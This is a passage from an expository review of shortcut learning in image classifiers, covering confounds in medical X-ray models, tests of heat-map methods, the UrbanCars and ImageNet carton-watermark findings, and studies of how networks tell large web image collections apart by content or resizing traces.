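A model can do worse at a new site without having learned a shortcut. The patients may have milder disease, the images may be less clear, or the labels may mean something different. In the pneumonia study, most Mount Sinai X-rays were portable scans of inpatients, while all the Indiana X-rays were of outpatients. The program that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays also counted a case as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sites used.

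Performance can drop even at the same site. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) describe a COVID-19 model with an AUC of 0.76 on one set of chest X-rays and 0.67 on another from the same institution. The second set covered a longer period, ending in January 2022 instead of February 2021, which may have changed the mix of patients.

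To show that a shortcut caused a drop, researchers need to test other explanations. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) tried to do this for COVID-19 detection models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Many earlier models had learned from positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, the same flaw as in the mugshot study.

DeGrave and colleagues built two datasets. One combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The other combined two collections from the Valencia region of Spain, which they expected to be more alike. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. The networks had an AUC of about 0.99 on held-out X-rays from the dataset they were trained on. On the dataset they weren't trained on, the AUC was 0.70 in one direction and 0.76 in the other,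 so they lost about half of their advantage over guessing.

They then tested several explanations for the drop:

- Large networks might be especially prone to learning confounds, but a smaller network and a logistic regression had the same problem.
- The networks predicted 14 other findings along with COVID-19, but training on a single label did not help.
- Some patients in the Spanish data had a positive laboratory test but perhaps no visible signs in the lungs. Counting a case as positive only if a radiologist had noted such signs did not remove the drop.

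DeGrave and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are the best remaining explanation. That seems likely, but these tests don't rule out other explanations, such as a loss of genuine detail in pictures copied from papers.

#### Editing the suspected cue

Editing the X-rays gives more direct evidence. Radiographers mark the left or right side of the body with a letter, and the marker's style differed between the sources of the positive and negative X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray and measured the network's output in log odds, where 0 means a 50% chance of COVID-19. The output for the positive X-ray dropped from 10.00 to 4.37, and the output for the negative one rose from −13.86 to −0.01.

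The control was 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive X-ray's output as much as the marker swap did, and only four raised the negative X-ray's output as much. This is strong evidence that the markers influenced the network's output for this pair. Swapping them had a large effect, but it did not reverse either answer at a 50% cut-off. The positive X-ray still had a predicted probability of about 99%, and the negative one ended just below 50%.

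The researchers also moved the shoulders in a negative patient's X-ray to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive patients' X-rays. The model's log odds of a positive result rose from −11.24 to −4.77, again more than random edits of the same size would explain.

#### Good results at a new site can mislead too

If two sites share a confound, a shortcut based on it will work at both. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could predict a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front, in both datasets. If either is related to COVID-19 in the same way at both sites, a model can use it without losing accuracy. The patient's position in the frame also differed in a similar way between COVID-positive and COVID-negative X-rays in both datasets.

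The evidence from DeGrave and colleagues shows that a single external test can miss a shortcut. It doesn't support their more precise conclusion that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, because the drop in performance could have other causes and they did not measure how much of the remaining performance came from shared confounds.

### Changing how strongly a model encodes an attribute

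The edits above work for a marker in a corner, but researchers can't cut a patient's age out of an X-ray. Age is also a legitimate cue for some diseases. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, therefore change how much information about age a model encodes, then measure whether its errors change too. The method works as follows:

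1. Train a network to predict a disease, with an extra output that predicts age from the same internal features.
2. Multiply the training signal from the age output by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the features encode age more strongly, and a negative one makes them encode it less.
3. Repeat this for 25 factors, with five random starting points for each, which gives 125 networks.
4. Freeze each network and train a linear probe to predict age from its features. The smaller the probe's average error, the more strongly the network encodes age.
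5. Measure how much each network's errors vary with patients' age, and test whether this is correlated with the probe's error.

For the last step, Brown and colleagues fit one logistic regression of the network's answers on age for patients with the disease and another for patients without it. If the slopes are $\beta_1$ and $\beta_0$, unfairness is

$$s = \frac{|\beta_1| + |\beta_0|}{2}$$

A value of 0 means error rates don't rise or fall steadily with age. Over $\Delta a$ years, performance changes by a factor of roughly $e^{s\Delta a}$, so at $s = 0.02$ it changes by about 22% per decade.

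Brown and colleagues use "shortcut" to mean an effect of the attribute that makes a model less fair without considerably improving its performance. This differs from a rule that fails on new data, though a single rule can have both problems.

The researchers first applied the method to pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Patients with an effusion were 3.1 years older on average than those without. They also selected patients to create a biased dataset with a larger age gap and a balanced one with almost none. They then tested a skin-disease model that recognised acne. A negative correlation in the table means that networks with less information about age were fairer.

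| Task | Average age gap | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, biased data | 11.2 years | −0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced data | About 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.075 |

As expected, the correlation in the effusion results was strongest in the biased data and undetectable in the balanced data. The results also show that how well a network encodes age is a poor measure of how much it depends on age. Among networks whose probes predicted age with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of age for those trained on balanced data and about 47% for those trained on biased data.

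The acne result is less clear. The model was less sensitive to acne in older patients, but Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut does not appear to be the main cause, because the correlation (−0.18) was not significant. Yet it is close to the −0.22 that they count as evidence of a shortcut for effusion. The two p-values fall on either side of 0.05, which is a weak basis for treating the cases differently.

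The method also found that a model for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) depended on race. Networks that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair, with a correlation of 0.47. Some of the fairer networks performed as well as the original, so reducing this dependence did not seem to require a loss of performance.

The method needs a label for the attribute and enough patients in each group to measure fairness. It also assumes that the training factor changes little besides the encoding of age. For effusion, strongly suppressing the encoding of age reduced overall performance, perhaps because some signs of age are also signs of disease. Brown and colleagues excluded networks with an AUC below 0.8 from the correlation, but smaller losses in performance could still affect it.

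### Do heat maps show what a model relied on?

Heat maps appeal to researchers because they don't require a guess about which cue to test. DeGrave and colleagues' maps highlighted the side markers, for example, before any editing. But a highlighted marker could mean that the network had learned to associate the marker with COVID-19, or only that a bright letter on a dark background strongly affects the calculation.

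Clark and colleagues used their watermark networks to separate these explanations. They applied five methods for producing heat maps, including layer-wise relevance propagation with the settings from the study of the horse tag. If $r_p$ is the importance of pixel $p$, $W$ the watermarked area and $N$ the number of pixels in the picture, the relative importance of the watermark is

$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{p\in W}|r_p|}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}|r_p|}$$

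An RIW of 1 means that the area is as important as the average for the picture. RIW was about 2 for all the networks when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent. If heat maps showed which cues a network had learned to associate with the classes, RIW should have been much higher for the confounded networks than for the others. Depending on the method, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in RIW, while whether the training data were confounded or balanced explained only 2% to 3%. RIW was highest for the networks that had never seen a watermark in training.

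The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge filter, which uses no network. When Clark and colleagues reversed the numbers that represent bright and dark and retrained the networks, performance stayed about the same, but two of the five methods now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without a watermark.

The researchers obtained similar results with a cue that covered the whole picture. They trained networks on 15,000 photographs each of animals and vehicles, darkening half of the animals and brightening half of the vehicles. These networks relied on lightness, since their AUC fell from 0.968 to 0.643 when lightness no longer went with the class. Yet for four of the five methods, the importance assigned to lightness depended mainly on how bright the test picture was and differed little between confounded, balanced and unaltered training.

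Clark and colleagues conclude that heat maps depend more on visual prominence than on what the model has learned. This is convincing for these methods, but the watermark also lowered the AUC of networks trained without one. A heat map that highlights the watermark for those networks may therefore correctly show that it influenced the output. The map does not show whether the network learned to associate the watermark with a class. The RIW calculation also ignores whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, and signed maps might distinguish the networks better.

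Clark and colleagues argue that researchers should re-examine earlier successes such as the horse tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues had also removed that tag and pasted it onto another picture, so their conclusion doesn't rest on the heat map alone. Heat maps of the deep network had also highlighted the horse instead of the tag, so prominence can't be the only influence on what a heat map highlights. Still, a heat map is best used to choose which region to edit, with an edit of an equally prominent region as a control.

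### Comparing the heat maps of three models

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* offers a more quantitative method, called OSCAR. It compares the network under test with two others. One learns the same task from data in which the suspected attribute, such as sex, is balanced across the labels. The other learns to predict the attribute itself. The method then has four steps:

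1. Make a heat map for every test picture with each of the three networks.
2. Divide the pictures into regions and rank the regions of each map by average importance.
3. Take each region's median rank over all the pictures, which gives one ranking per network.
4. Calculate how closely the tested network's ranking matches the attribute network's, after accounting for the similarity of both to the balanced network's.

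If $r_{TS}$ is the correlation between the tested and attribute networks' rankings, and $r_{TB}$ and $r_{SB}$ are their correlations with the balanced network's ranking, the result is the partial correlation

$$\rho = \frac{r_{TS} - r_{TB}\,r_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TB}^2)(1-r_{SB}^2)}}$$

Accounting for the balanced network should remove some of the effect of visual prominence, because a bright marker would be near the top of all three rankings, but it may not remove all of it. If the rankings resemble one another only because of prominence, and all three correlations are 0.6, the partial correlation is 0.24/0.64, or 0.375. If all three correlations equal $r$, where $r$ is between 0 and 1, the partial correlation is $r/(1+r)$, which is below 0.5. A moderate score can therefore arise without a shortcut, but a score of 0.9 would be hard to explain by prominence alone.

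OSCAR's scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 for networks that predicted hair colour from faces, effusion from chest X-rays and Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. All three networks were trained on data in which the label was strongly linked with sex or gender. For the faces and X-rays, only 50 of 10,000 training pictures did not follow this pattern. High scores are unsurprising with such data, because predicting the label is almost the same task as predicting sex.

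The results with weaker links are more informative. As the share of exceptions rose to 40%, the score fell towards zero for the chest X-rays and became negative for the faces. Linear probe results changed much less. A probe on a ResNet-50's features predicted sex from X-rays with an AUC of 0.924 when there were 50 exceptions and 0.909 when the data were balanced. The model still encoded sex, but its heat maps resembled the sex classifier's less after accounting for what both shared with the balanced network's. For the chest X-rays, the plain correlation between the tested network's ranking and the sex classifier's hardly changed, so this result depends on the comparison with the balanced network.

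The researchers also tested whether the highlighted regions affected decisions. Without retraining, they gave less weight to regions that OSCAR linked to the attribute and more to those it linked to the task. For the ResNet-50 that predicted hair colour, accuracy on the worst-performing combination of hair colour and gender rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. Shuffled maps gave 21.1% on average, so the location of the regions mattered. On chest X-rays, the same method raised one network's worst-group accuracy from 25.9% to 30.3% but lowered another's from 34.6% to 33.4%.

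OSCAR is therefore better supported for cues in a fixed place, such as part of a face, than for diffuse ones. It requires a label for the suspected attribute and pictures that line up with one another. It also depends on the quality of the underlying heat maps.

### When a model has several shortcuts

Testing one cue at a time can underestimate reliance on shortcuts, because another cue may compensate for the missing one. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) studied this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* using UrbanCars, a dataset for telling urban cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. They pasted each car onto a background and added another object beside it. In the training pictures, the background and the object each matched the type of car 95% of the time. For example, an urban car might appear in an alley with a fire hydrant, and a country car on a forest road with a cow.

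A ResNet-50 scored 97.6% on test pictures with the same mix. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was misleading and by 11.2 points when only the object was. When both were misleading, it fell by 69.2 points, far more than the sum of the two. Testing either cue alone would have suggested that the network relied mostly on the car.

Li and colleagues then tried methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts. One of them, Group DRO, gives more weight in training to the groups of pictures on which the network does worst. Defining those groups requires labels for the cues. The table shows how far each network's accuracy fell below its score on the usual mix.

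| Training | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.3 points | 11.2 points | 69.2 points |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Reducing reliance on one cue more than doubled the loss from the other. Retesting only the labeled cue would have made the treatment look successful. The treated networks still did better than the original when both cues were misleading. Using labels for both cues reduced all three losses but lowered accuracy on the usual mix to 91.6%.

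#### The watermark on ImageNet's cartons

Li and colleagues also found a previously unnoticed shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures in its "carton" class have a Chinese watermark across the centre with the name of a carton factory or a contact person. None of the carton pictures in the validation set has one. When the researchers added a similar watermark to every validation picture, a ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points.

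The rise for cartons is the better evidence of a shortcut, because a mark that only obscured the pictures would not have caused a rise. Much of the overall 26.7-point loss of accuracy probably came from the watermark covering the object or making the picture unfamiliar, since the average probability that the network gave to "carton" across all the validation pictures rose by only 7.6 points.

Newer and larger models were also affected, though usually less. A CLIP model tested without further training on ImageNet lost 4.4 points overall and gained 12 on cartons. Watermarked pictures of cartons also appear in LAION, a web collection used to train some versions of CLIP, so training on more web data doesn't necessarily remove the shortcut.

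Retraining ResNet-50's last layer with stylised pictures cut the accuracy it lost on stylised images from 69.4 to 64.0 points, but raised the accuracy it gained from the watermark on carton images from 30 to 36 points. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so the six-point increase amounts to three pictures. The evidence that a remedy for one shortcut strengthens another is therefore much better for UrbanCars than for ImageNet.

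#### Why JPEG traces gave a different result

By contrast, Stojnić and colleagues found in 2026 that a remedy trained only against JPEG traces also made image encoders less sensitive to resizing and camera traces. These cues may be more closely related than a background and a fire hydrant are. Compression, resizing and cameras all affect fine detail, so the encoder may represent them with some of the same features, and suppressing those features would make it less sensitive to all three.

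The training signals also differed. In UrbanCars, the neglected cue still predicted the label in 95% of the training pictures, so a network that stopped using the background could lower its loss by relying more on the object. The layer that Stojnić and colleagues added to their encoders did not learn from class labels, so no training signal directly pushed it toward another cue to the class.

These explanations are plausible, but neither study tested them against each other. A future study could do so by applying the UrbanCars remedies to two related cues that both predict the label, such as compression and resizing. If reliance on resizing still rose when the remedy targeted compression, the incentive would matter more than the similarity of the cues.

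## How do models tell which dataset an image came from?

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) proposed a game called "Name That Dataset", in which a classifier has to name the dataset a picture came from. They used it to check whether research datasets are fair samples of the visual world. If the datasets were fair samples, their pictures would be hard to tell apart. They took 1,000 training pictures from each of 12 datasets and described them by simple features, such as 32×32-pixel thumbnails or edge directions. Their best linear classifier labelled 39% of new pictures correctly, compared with 8% by chance, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training pictures.

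Part of this is unsurprising, because some of the datasets specialised in street scenes or in single objects on a plain background. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test on cars cut out of pictures from five datasets, and accuracy was 61%, against 20% by chance. The cars easiest to match to their dataset looked different. Caltech-101 mostly showed them from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and small objects often hid part of the cars in LabelMe. But a cut-out car also keeps traces of the camera, the compression and the picture's original size, so the 61% could come from either these traces or the visible differences between the cars. Later researchers have disagreed about which matters more.

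### Three large web collections

In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the dataset-guessing test with three much larger and more varied collections: YFCC (100 million pictures from Flickr), CC (12 million captioned pictures from the web), and DataComp (a billion captioned pictures from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages). They trained a ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, on a million pictures from each collection and tested it on 10,000 new ones from each. It named the right collection for 84.7% of the new pictures, compared with 33.3% by chance.

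They then added ImageNet, LAION and pictures from Wikipedia, and tested every combination of three collections out of the six. Accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%, with the lowest score for CC, DataComp and LAION. DataComp and LAION should be hard to separate because both contain images from Common Crawl that were selected with CLIP to fit their captions.

People did far worse than the network. Twenty machine-learning researchers each labelled 100 pictures from YFCC, CC and DataComp, and they averaged 45.4% accuracy even though they could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked. A ConvNeXt with only 7,000 parameters, instead of the usual 27 million, scored 72.4%. A fairly simple cue must therefore be enough to identify the source of many pictures. That cue could still be part of what the pictures show, such as the white backgrounds that three of the participants associated with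 DataComp.

As a same-source control, Liu and He drew three sets of pictures from YFCC alone and trained a network to tell them apart. Without augmentation, it memorised up to 10,000 pictures per set, but training failed with 100,000. Its accuracy on held-out pictures stayed at about 33%, or chance, even when it had labelled every training picture correctly. The 84.7% accuracy therefore reflects real differences between the collections, but it doesn't show what they are.

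The control would not show whether a network recognised the styles of individual Flickr users, because Liu and He assigned the pictures to the three sets individually rather than by user. This gap is small, and the same problem arises when scans of the same patient are assigned individually.

### Ruling out compression and colour

Liu and He considered whether the network might be using JPEG traces or differences in how the datasets store colour. To disrupt such cues, they corrupted all the training and test images, and trained a new network for each corruption.

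| Corruption | Weaker version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Colour changes | 81.1% | 80.2% |
| Blur | 80.9% | 78.1% |
| Added noise | 77.3% | 75.1% |
| Resolution reduced to 64×64 or 32×32 | 78.4% | 68.4% |

Accuracy stayed well above chance throughout, so Liu and He infer that low-level signatures are not mainly responsible. As further evidence, they note that accuracy rose from 72.4% with 10,000 training pictures per collection to 84.7% with a million, just as accuracy in object recognition rises with more training data. The network's learned features were also of some use for recognising objects. A linear classifier trained on them labelled 27.7% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 6.7% for features from a network with random weights.

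The corruption tests are good evidence that the network can identify an image's dataset without exact compression traces. They are weaker evidence about low-level cues in general, because Liu and He applied one corruption at a time and each new network could use any cue that survived. One cue could therefore replace another, as happened with the background and the added object in the networks trained on UrbanCars.

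The other two arguments rule out memorisation, but they aren't evidence that the models use image content. Compression traces carry over to new pictures from the same collection just as well as objects do, so more training data would help a model learn either. Features for edges and textures would also beat random weights on ImageNet, where the BagNets did well using only small patches.

The network could have used a picture's original size as an indirect cue, even after resizing. Before testing, Liu and He resized every picture so that its shorter side was 256 pixels and cut a 224×224 square from the middle. They conclude that the network could not directly exploit differences in resolution. But a picture enlarged from 100 pixels looks softer than one shrunk from 640 pixels. None of the corruptions was designed to remove this difference, though blurring and reducing the resolution would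 both weaken it.

### Keeping one kind of information

*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (Zeng, Yin and Liu, 2024) kept one kind of information at a time and discarded the rest, instead of removing suspicious cues. A new classifier was trained on each reduced version of the same three datasets. On unaltered images, a classifier scored 82.0% after a shorter training run than before.

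| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only (high frequencies) | 79.2% |
| Copies passed through an autoencoder | 77.4% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated depth of each pixel | 73.1% |
| Edges | 71.0% |
| Gradual changes only (low frequencies) | 70.4% |
| Map of 150 kinds of thing, such as wall or sky | 69.8% |
| Paragraph-long caption | 66.1% |
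| One-sentence caption | 63.8% |
| Labelled boxes around objects | 61.9% |
| Pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour | 48.5% |

The captions are the best evidence that the collections differ in what they show. LLaVA, a vision-language model, wrote them, and the classifier received only the text. The wording could still carry a little information about how the images were processed, since LLaVA uses a CLIP encoder and Ramos and colleagues found that such encoders retain traces of resizing and compression. But that information seems unlikely to raise accuracy to twice the chance level.

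Other results support this. A simple classifier given only a list of the objects in each picture reached 52.0% accuracy. Zeng and colleagues also used a single image generator to make new pictures from the short captions, so the new pictures kept nothing from the original files except what the captions contained. Accuracy on these was 58.1%. Based on the captions, YFCC appears to have many outdoor scenes and groups of people, while DataComp appears to have many products, logos and plain backgrounds.

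The results for edges and outlines are harder to interpret. Zeng and colleagues conclude that object shape and spatial layout vary significantly between the collections, but they extracted the edges and outlines before the final resizing. Enlarging a small picture thickens these lines, and shrinking a large one makes them faint, so the classifier could have used line thickness to infer the picture's original size. Extracting the edges after resizing would reduce this problem, although a picture blurred by enlargement would still have fewer fine edges.

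The autoencoder compresses each picture and rebuilds it, which should remove many JPEG traces. Accuracy fell by only 4.6 points, so Zeng and colleagues suggest that low-level bias may matter less than content. This test has the same weakness as the corruption tests, because the rebuilt copy of a soft picture is also likely to be soft.

The cues in the table overlap heavily, so their scores can't be added up to explain the 82% accuracy. Fine detail alone raises accuracy 45.9 points above chance and gradual changes alone raise it 37.1 points, which adds up to 83 points, but the whole image raises it only 48.7. Because of this overlap, a high score for one cue doesn't mean that another is unimportant.

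Zeng and colleagues also cut each image into patches of 16×16 pixels and shuffled them, and accuracy was almost as high as on unaltered images. The cues that identify a dataset are therefore present in small regions. A trace of resizing would be such a cue, and so would the texture of a plain white background.

### Original size as a signature

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that resolution is the main signature of a dataset. They measured each image's size as the average of its height and width and found that the distribution of sizes differed clearly between datasets. YFCC images were mostly similar in size, while DataComp images varied widely. At around 100 pixels, most images came from DataComp, and at around 640 pixels, CC was the most common source.

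The way people built and distributed the collections probably explains some of this:

- For DataComp, the makers shrank pictures during download so that the longest side was at most 512 pixels, according to *DataComp* (2023).
- For CC, they kept only JPEG files larger than 400 pixels, according to its dataset card on Hugging Face.
- For YFCC, the standard download links lead to a medium-sized version of about 500×500 pixels, according to the notes hosted by ApertureData.

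Such rules don't depend on what a particular picture shows. Size can still be related to content, because a 100-pixel picture on a web page is more likely to be a logo or product thumbnail than a landscape.

Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks of different designs, all pretrained on ImageNet, on 10,000 pictures from each collection. The networks scored between 84.2% and 86.5%. The pictures they misclassified tended to have sizes common in more than one collection. These errors are consistent with the networks relying on size, but they would also occur if the networks recognised product thumbnails and landscapes, so Saleknia and Sabokrou ran three further experiments.

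#### Pictures with no content

In the first, they gave the trained networks computer-generated textures that showed nothing in particular. The networks assigned 746 to 831 of 1,000 textures at 100×100 pixels to DataComp. At 640×640 pixels, they assigned only 226 to 260 of 1,000 to DataComp and 493 to 571 to CC.

This is the strongest evidence that the networks' decisions can depend on resizing traces, because a texture's chance resemblance to DataComp's digital graphics would not explain why the answer changed with size. The experiment doesn't show how much size matters for a photograph of a beach, where the networks have other evidence to use. Even without such evidence, the networks assigned about half of the 640-pixel textures to collections other than CC, so the cue was far from decisive.

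#### Resizing twice

Next, they shrank every picture to 112×112 pixels before enlarging it to the usual 224×224. This makes a picture originally 640 pixels wide almost as blurry as one originally 100 pixels wide. Accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%.

Saleknia and Sabokrou attribute the drop to the loss of resizing traces. But a 112×112 image has a quarter as many pixels as a 224×224 one, so the extra step also removes small objects, lettering and surface texture. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two losses. Accuracy was also still around 70%, more than twice the chance level, so the images retained plenty of information about which dataset they came from.

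The drop also seems to depend on the training set-up. Liu and He shrank images to 64×64 pixels, which removes even more detail, but their network still scored 78.4% after training on 100 times as many images per dataset. Perhaps a network trained on more examples learns to use cues that remain after shrinking, whether or not those cues are part of the content.

The two teams also prepared their images differently. Resizing a wide photograph directly to a square squashes it, and a network could infer the original proportions from the distortion. Resizing twice would not remove this cue. Liu and He cropped out a square, which avoids the distortion.

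#### What resizing leaves out

The third experiment tried to isolate the traces. For each picture $x$, Saleknia and Sabokrou resized it to 224×224 with an operation $D$, returned it to its original size with an operation $U$, and subtracted the original:

$$r = U(D(x)) - x$$

Networks trained on these residual images scored 88.5% to 89.4%, higher than on the originals. Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that resizing adds signals specific to each dataset.

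However, a residual is mostly the fine detail lost in the smaller version. It shows object edges, lettering and surface texture, so it contains much of the picture's content. Zeng and colleagues had already reached 79.2% accuracy from fine detail alone.

The residual may also reveal the original image's size more plainly than an ordinary picture does. When the original is only 100 pixels wide, $D$ enlarges it and loses almost nothing, so the residual is nearly blank, whereas $D$ discards a lot of detail from a 640-pixel-wide original and leaves a residual full of lines. A network could learn to assign blank residuals to DataComp, but ordinary training includes no blank residuals. The high score therefore shows that residuals predict the collection, but it is poor evidence about what a network trained on ordinary pictures relies on.

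#### Why more training data helps

Saleknia and Sabokrou also suggest that more training data improves accuracy because a larger sample gives the network a better estimate of each collection's mix of image sizes. This is unlikely, because in their own plots 2,000 pictures from CC already match the size distribution of the full collection almost perfectly, while Liu and He's accuracy was still rising between 100,000 and a million pictures per collection. A better version of the argument would be that the network needs many examples to learn to infer a picture's size from its pixels.

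### Clustering without labels

Training a classifier on dataset labels rewards any cue that separates the collections. Saleknia and Sabokrou therefore propose a method that doesn't use the labels until the end:

1. Convert each picture into an embedding with DINOv2, an encoder that learned from pictures without labels.
2. Compress the embeddings to 20 numbers each with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar pictures close together.
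3. Divide the pictures into three clusters with k-means, which groups points around three centres.
4. Match each cluster to a collection in the way that gives the highest accuracy.

They chose DINOv2 partly because it is trained to produce similar embeddings for different crops of the same picture. This should make it less sensitive to resolution, consistent with what Ramos and colleagues found for such encoders.

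Clustering accuracy was 46.95%. Saleknia and Sabokrou describe this as near chance and conclude that most of the separability reported earlier came from low-level cues. Larger versions of DINOv2 gave similar results. As a check, they applied the method to ordinary benchmarks, where it recovered CIFAR-10 classes with 81.8% accuracy and cat and dog breeds with 84.1%.

K-means finds the largest differences among the pictures, which aren't necessarily the differences between collections. Suppose two collections each have equal numbers of indoor and outdoor pictures, but every picture in the first shows a person and none in the second does. Two clusters might well separate indoor from outdoor pictures, which would score 50%, even though the presence of a person identifies the collection perfectly. The success on CIFAR-10 doesn't rule out this problem, because CIFAR-10 pictures differ most obviously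 in the kind of object they show.

Saleknia and Sabokrou enlarged DataComp pictures with an AI upscaling program and tried to separate the results from the originals. Clustering scored 50.0%, which is chance, whereas a linear probe on the same DINOv2 embeddings scored 76.6%. They count this in favour of clustering, since the two sets show the same things and a measure of content should find no difference. But clustering missed a difference that was present in the embeddings, and it could miss a modest difference in content in the same way.

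The result also weakens the case for using a probe instead. A linear probe on DINOv2 embeddings scored 66.9% on the three collections, but the upscaling experiment shows that the embeddings retain traces of resizing, which could account for some of that score.

#### Two lower bounds

Saleknia and Sabokrou define semantic bias as how well one can distinguish the collections from their high-level content alone. That definition allows a direct comparison with the captions. If $p_i(s)$ is the share of pictures in collection $i$ that have content $s$, the best possible accuracy from content among $K$ equally common collections is

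$$A = \frac{1}{K}\sum_s \max_i\, p_i(s)$$

The best rule assigns each kind of content to the collection where it is most common. No other rule based on content does better, so the accuracy of any such rule is a lower bound on $A$. The 47% from clustering and the 66% from long captions are therefore compatible, and 66% is the more informative bound. Unless the captions contain a lot of information about processing, content alone can identify the collection about two times in three.

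Even the 47% is well above 33.3%, and Saleknia and Sabokrou accept that some difference in content remains. They found that the correctly clustered pictures from CC mostly showed people, clothing and indoor scenes, while those from DataComp showed products and graphics and those from YFCC showed outdoor views. CLIP matched 84% to 86% of these pictures to the expected theme. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they wrote the prompts after looking at pictures that the clustering had already sorted. But the themes are similar to those that Zeng and colleagues found by other means.

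### An experiment that would separate the explanations

There is good evidence that the three collections differ in content and that networks can use resizing traces. How accurate a network would be without information about size is still unknown. The most direct test is to give the collections the same mix of sizes before training:

1. Download the original files again where they are still available, because a 512-pixel file from DataComp may be a shrunken copy of a larger picture.
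2. Sort the pictures into narrow bands of width and height, and draw equal numbers from each collection within each band.
3. Resize them all with the same software, train a new network and test it on held-out pictures matched in the same way.
4. Train a second network on equally many unmatched pictures, since a smaller training set lowers accuracy by itself.

If a network trained on size-matched images did about as well as one trained on unmatched images, size would not be necessary for the high scores. If it did much worse, matching could have removed either resizing traces or differences in content, because it also changes the proportion of logos and landscapes in each collection. Training caption classifiers on the same matched and unmatched samples would help to tell these explanations apart. Caption accuracy should also fall if matching removed differences in content, but it should hardly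 change if matching removed only resizing traces.

The matched pictures would also provide the missing control for resizing twice. Size no longer identifies the dataset among them, so any drop in accuracy after the extra resize would come mainly from lost detail. If accuracy still fell by 13 to 18 points, as in the original experiment, resizing traces would explain little of that drop.

Researchers could test whether the existing networks rely on image size by repeating the texture experiment with photographs. They would shrink large pictures from CC and YFCC to 100 pixels and give them to a network trained in the usual way. The loss of detail might cause errors towards any dataset, but reliance on size should shift the network's answers towards DataComp.
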